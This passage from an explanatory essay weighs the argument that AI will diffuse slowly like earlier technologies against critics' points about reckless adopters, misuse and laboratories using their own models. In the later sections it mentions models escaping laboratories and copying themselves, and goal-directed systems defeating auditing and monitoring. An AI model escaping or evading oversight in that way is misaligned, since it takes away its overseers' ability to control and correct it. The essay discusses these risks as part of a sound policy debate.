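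Cotra makes the same point by arguing that AI cannot replace every job until even the most cautious adopters use it, whereas a single adopter could cause the first disaster. If 1% of a technology's 10,000 eventual users adopt it in the first year, it already has 100 users. A study of the average adopter can therefore be accurate without helping to predict what the most reckless one will do.

The historical record may even be a reason to worry more about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan want society to rely on resilience, its ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They propose helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies find weaknesses in their computer systems, and having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders more carefully. Many of these organisations are slow adopters. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* uses American air traffic control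 as an example of institutional slowness, because it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. If hospitals take years to adopt useful AI, they may take years to adopt AI defences too. Attackers may get capable models much sooner, since Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Their answer draws on the history of computer security, which is a better precedent for this question than electric motors. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. A browser company can also protect millions of users with one update, so some defences can work before each organisation reorganises.

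This is good evidence that society can absorb a large improvement in hacking tools, but weaker evidence that the process will be painless. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put hospitals and power grids at real risk and admit that the American government has done little to prepare. Biological attacks are more worrying, because nobody can repair people's immune systems with a software update. But an attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills, which gives governments other steps to block.

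Slow diffusion reduces some dangers. If power companies wait years before letting AI control their networks, an unreliable model has fewer chances to cause a blackout, and engineers have more time to learn from small failures. This benefit depends on the caution of the organisations that run dangerous systems, so it does not protect against someone who wants to cause a blackout.

Narayanan and Kapoor also can't consistently use economic history to show that the risk is low. In a passage of their original essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, they reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there is "no useful reference class" for it. If they are right, slow electrification can't be the reference class for either a low or a high estimate.

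The AI Futures Project objects to this treatment of risk with an example from March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread, while "base-raters" noted that very bad outcomes are rare. The growthers were right, though one case can't show that they usually are, and Cowen noted that base rates are often more reliable than experts. The base-raters went wrong by trusting past frequencies when they had direct evidence of how the virus was spreading. Someone who cites electrification while ignoring tests of AI systems could make the same mistake.

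A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from slow diffusion that safety laws aimed at the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature. They compare such laws to planning for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have imagined it. The comparison is fair for the details of a distant future but less persuasive for dangers that people can already describe. A long wait would also give governments time to prepare, which is a reason to start the slow parts of that work early.

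### Laboratories, governments and armed forces

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that the average adopter matters much less than AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. His evidence is strongest for the laboratories. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) reports that Anthropic told participants it did all of its coding with Claude, up from 40–60% five months earlier, while other organisations were not getting the returns they expected because they had not reorganised. Anthropic's published figure for May 2026 was only "more than 80%" of new code, so "all" may be an exaggeration. Even so, the contrast supports both sides, because most organisations face the barriers that slowed earlier technologies, but those that could start a self-improving loop largely do not face them.

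*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce, counting AI agents, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Counting agents as staff probably overstates what they contribute, but nothing in the history of factories or offices makes this growth implausible.

Alexander's evidence is thinner for governments and armed forces. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than *AI 2027* had imagined. Someone who uses a chatbot several times a week may still use it lightly, and a contract is better evidence of an intention to use AI than of actual use. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* says that AI systems embedded in military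 "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, are accelerating assaults. Its signatories are campaigning against this practice, so the statement is not a neutral measurement, but the kind of harm it describes does not require any change in national productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that harm still requires deployment, where a company can restrict and monitor what an agent does. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that the obstacles to deployment remain even when model development speeds up, and that people overstate how easily laboratories can get around them by using models internally.

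The strength of this reply depends on what counts as deployment. If it means releasing a product to customers, there are many opportunities to prevent harm, but some harms can come earlier. A thief could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape from the laboratory. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model is capable of escaping and copying itself, and that safety should not depend on either being difficult. If deployment also includes letting a laboratory's own staff use a model, then nearly all harm requires deployment. But a laboratory can give its staff access as soon as it finishes training the model, long before a regulator or a customer has any say.

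Judging whether controls would hold at that stage requires evidence about AI systems. The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring are useful while AI is close to human ability. It expects them to fail against much more capable systems with goals of their own, and compares relying on them to using ordinary passwords against a hostile intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems are coming. The history of technology adoption can't resolve this disagreement, because electric motors and office computers had no goals that could lead them to evade human control.

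Narayanan also expects AI's abilities to develop continuously enough to give people a warning. In a discussion with Cotra, he says he thinks progress is continuous by default and that good research can make it more so. He adds that policy would be in a very bad position without continuity, since people could demand costly protection against almost any sudden danger, such as an alien landing. That is a fair reason to demand measurable warning signs, but it is not evidence that they will appear.

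Cotra worries most that companies will use AI almost entirely to improve AI, so that its effects reach everyone else late and suddenly. She and Narayanan agree that measuring how AI companies use their own systems would be a practical response. Narayanan strongly supports this and thinks it would restrict companies much less than a limit on open models. Such measurements would cover the adopters Alexander considers most important, which surveys of ordinary workers and firms largely miss.
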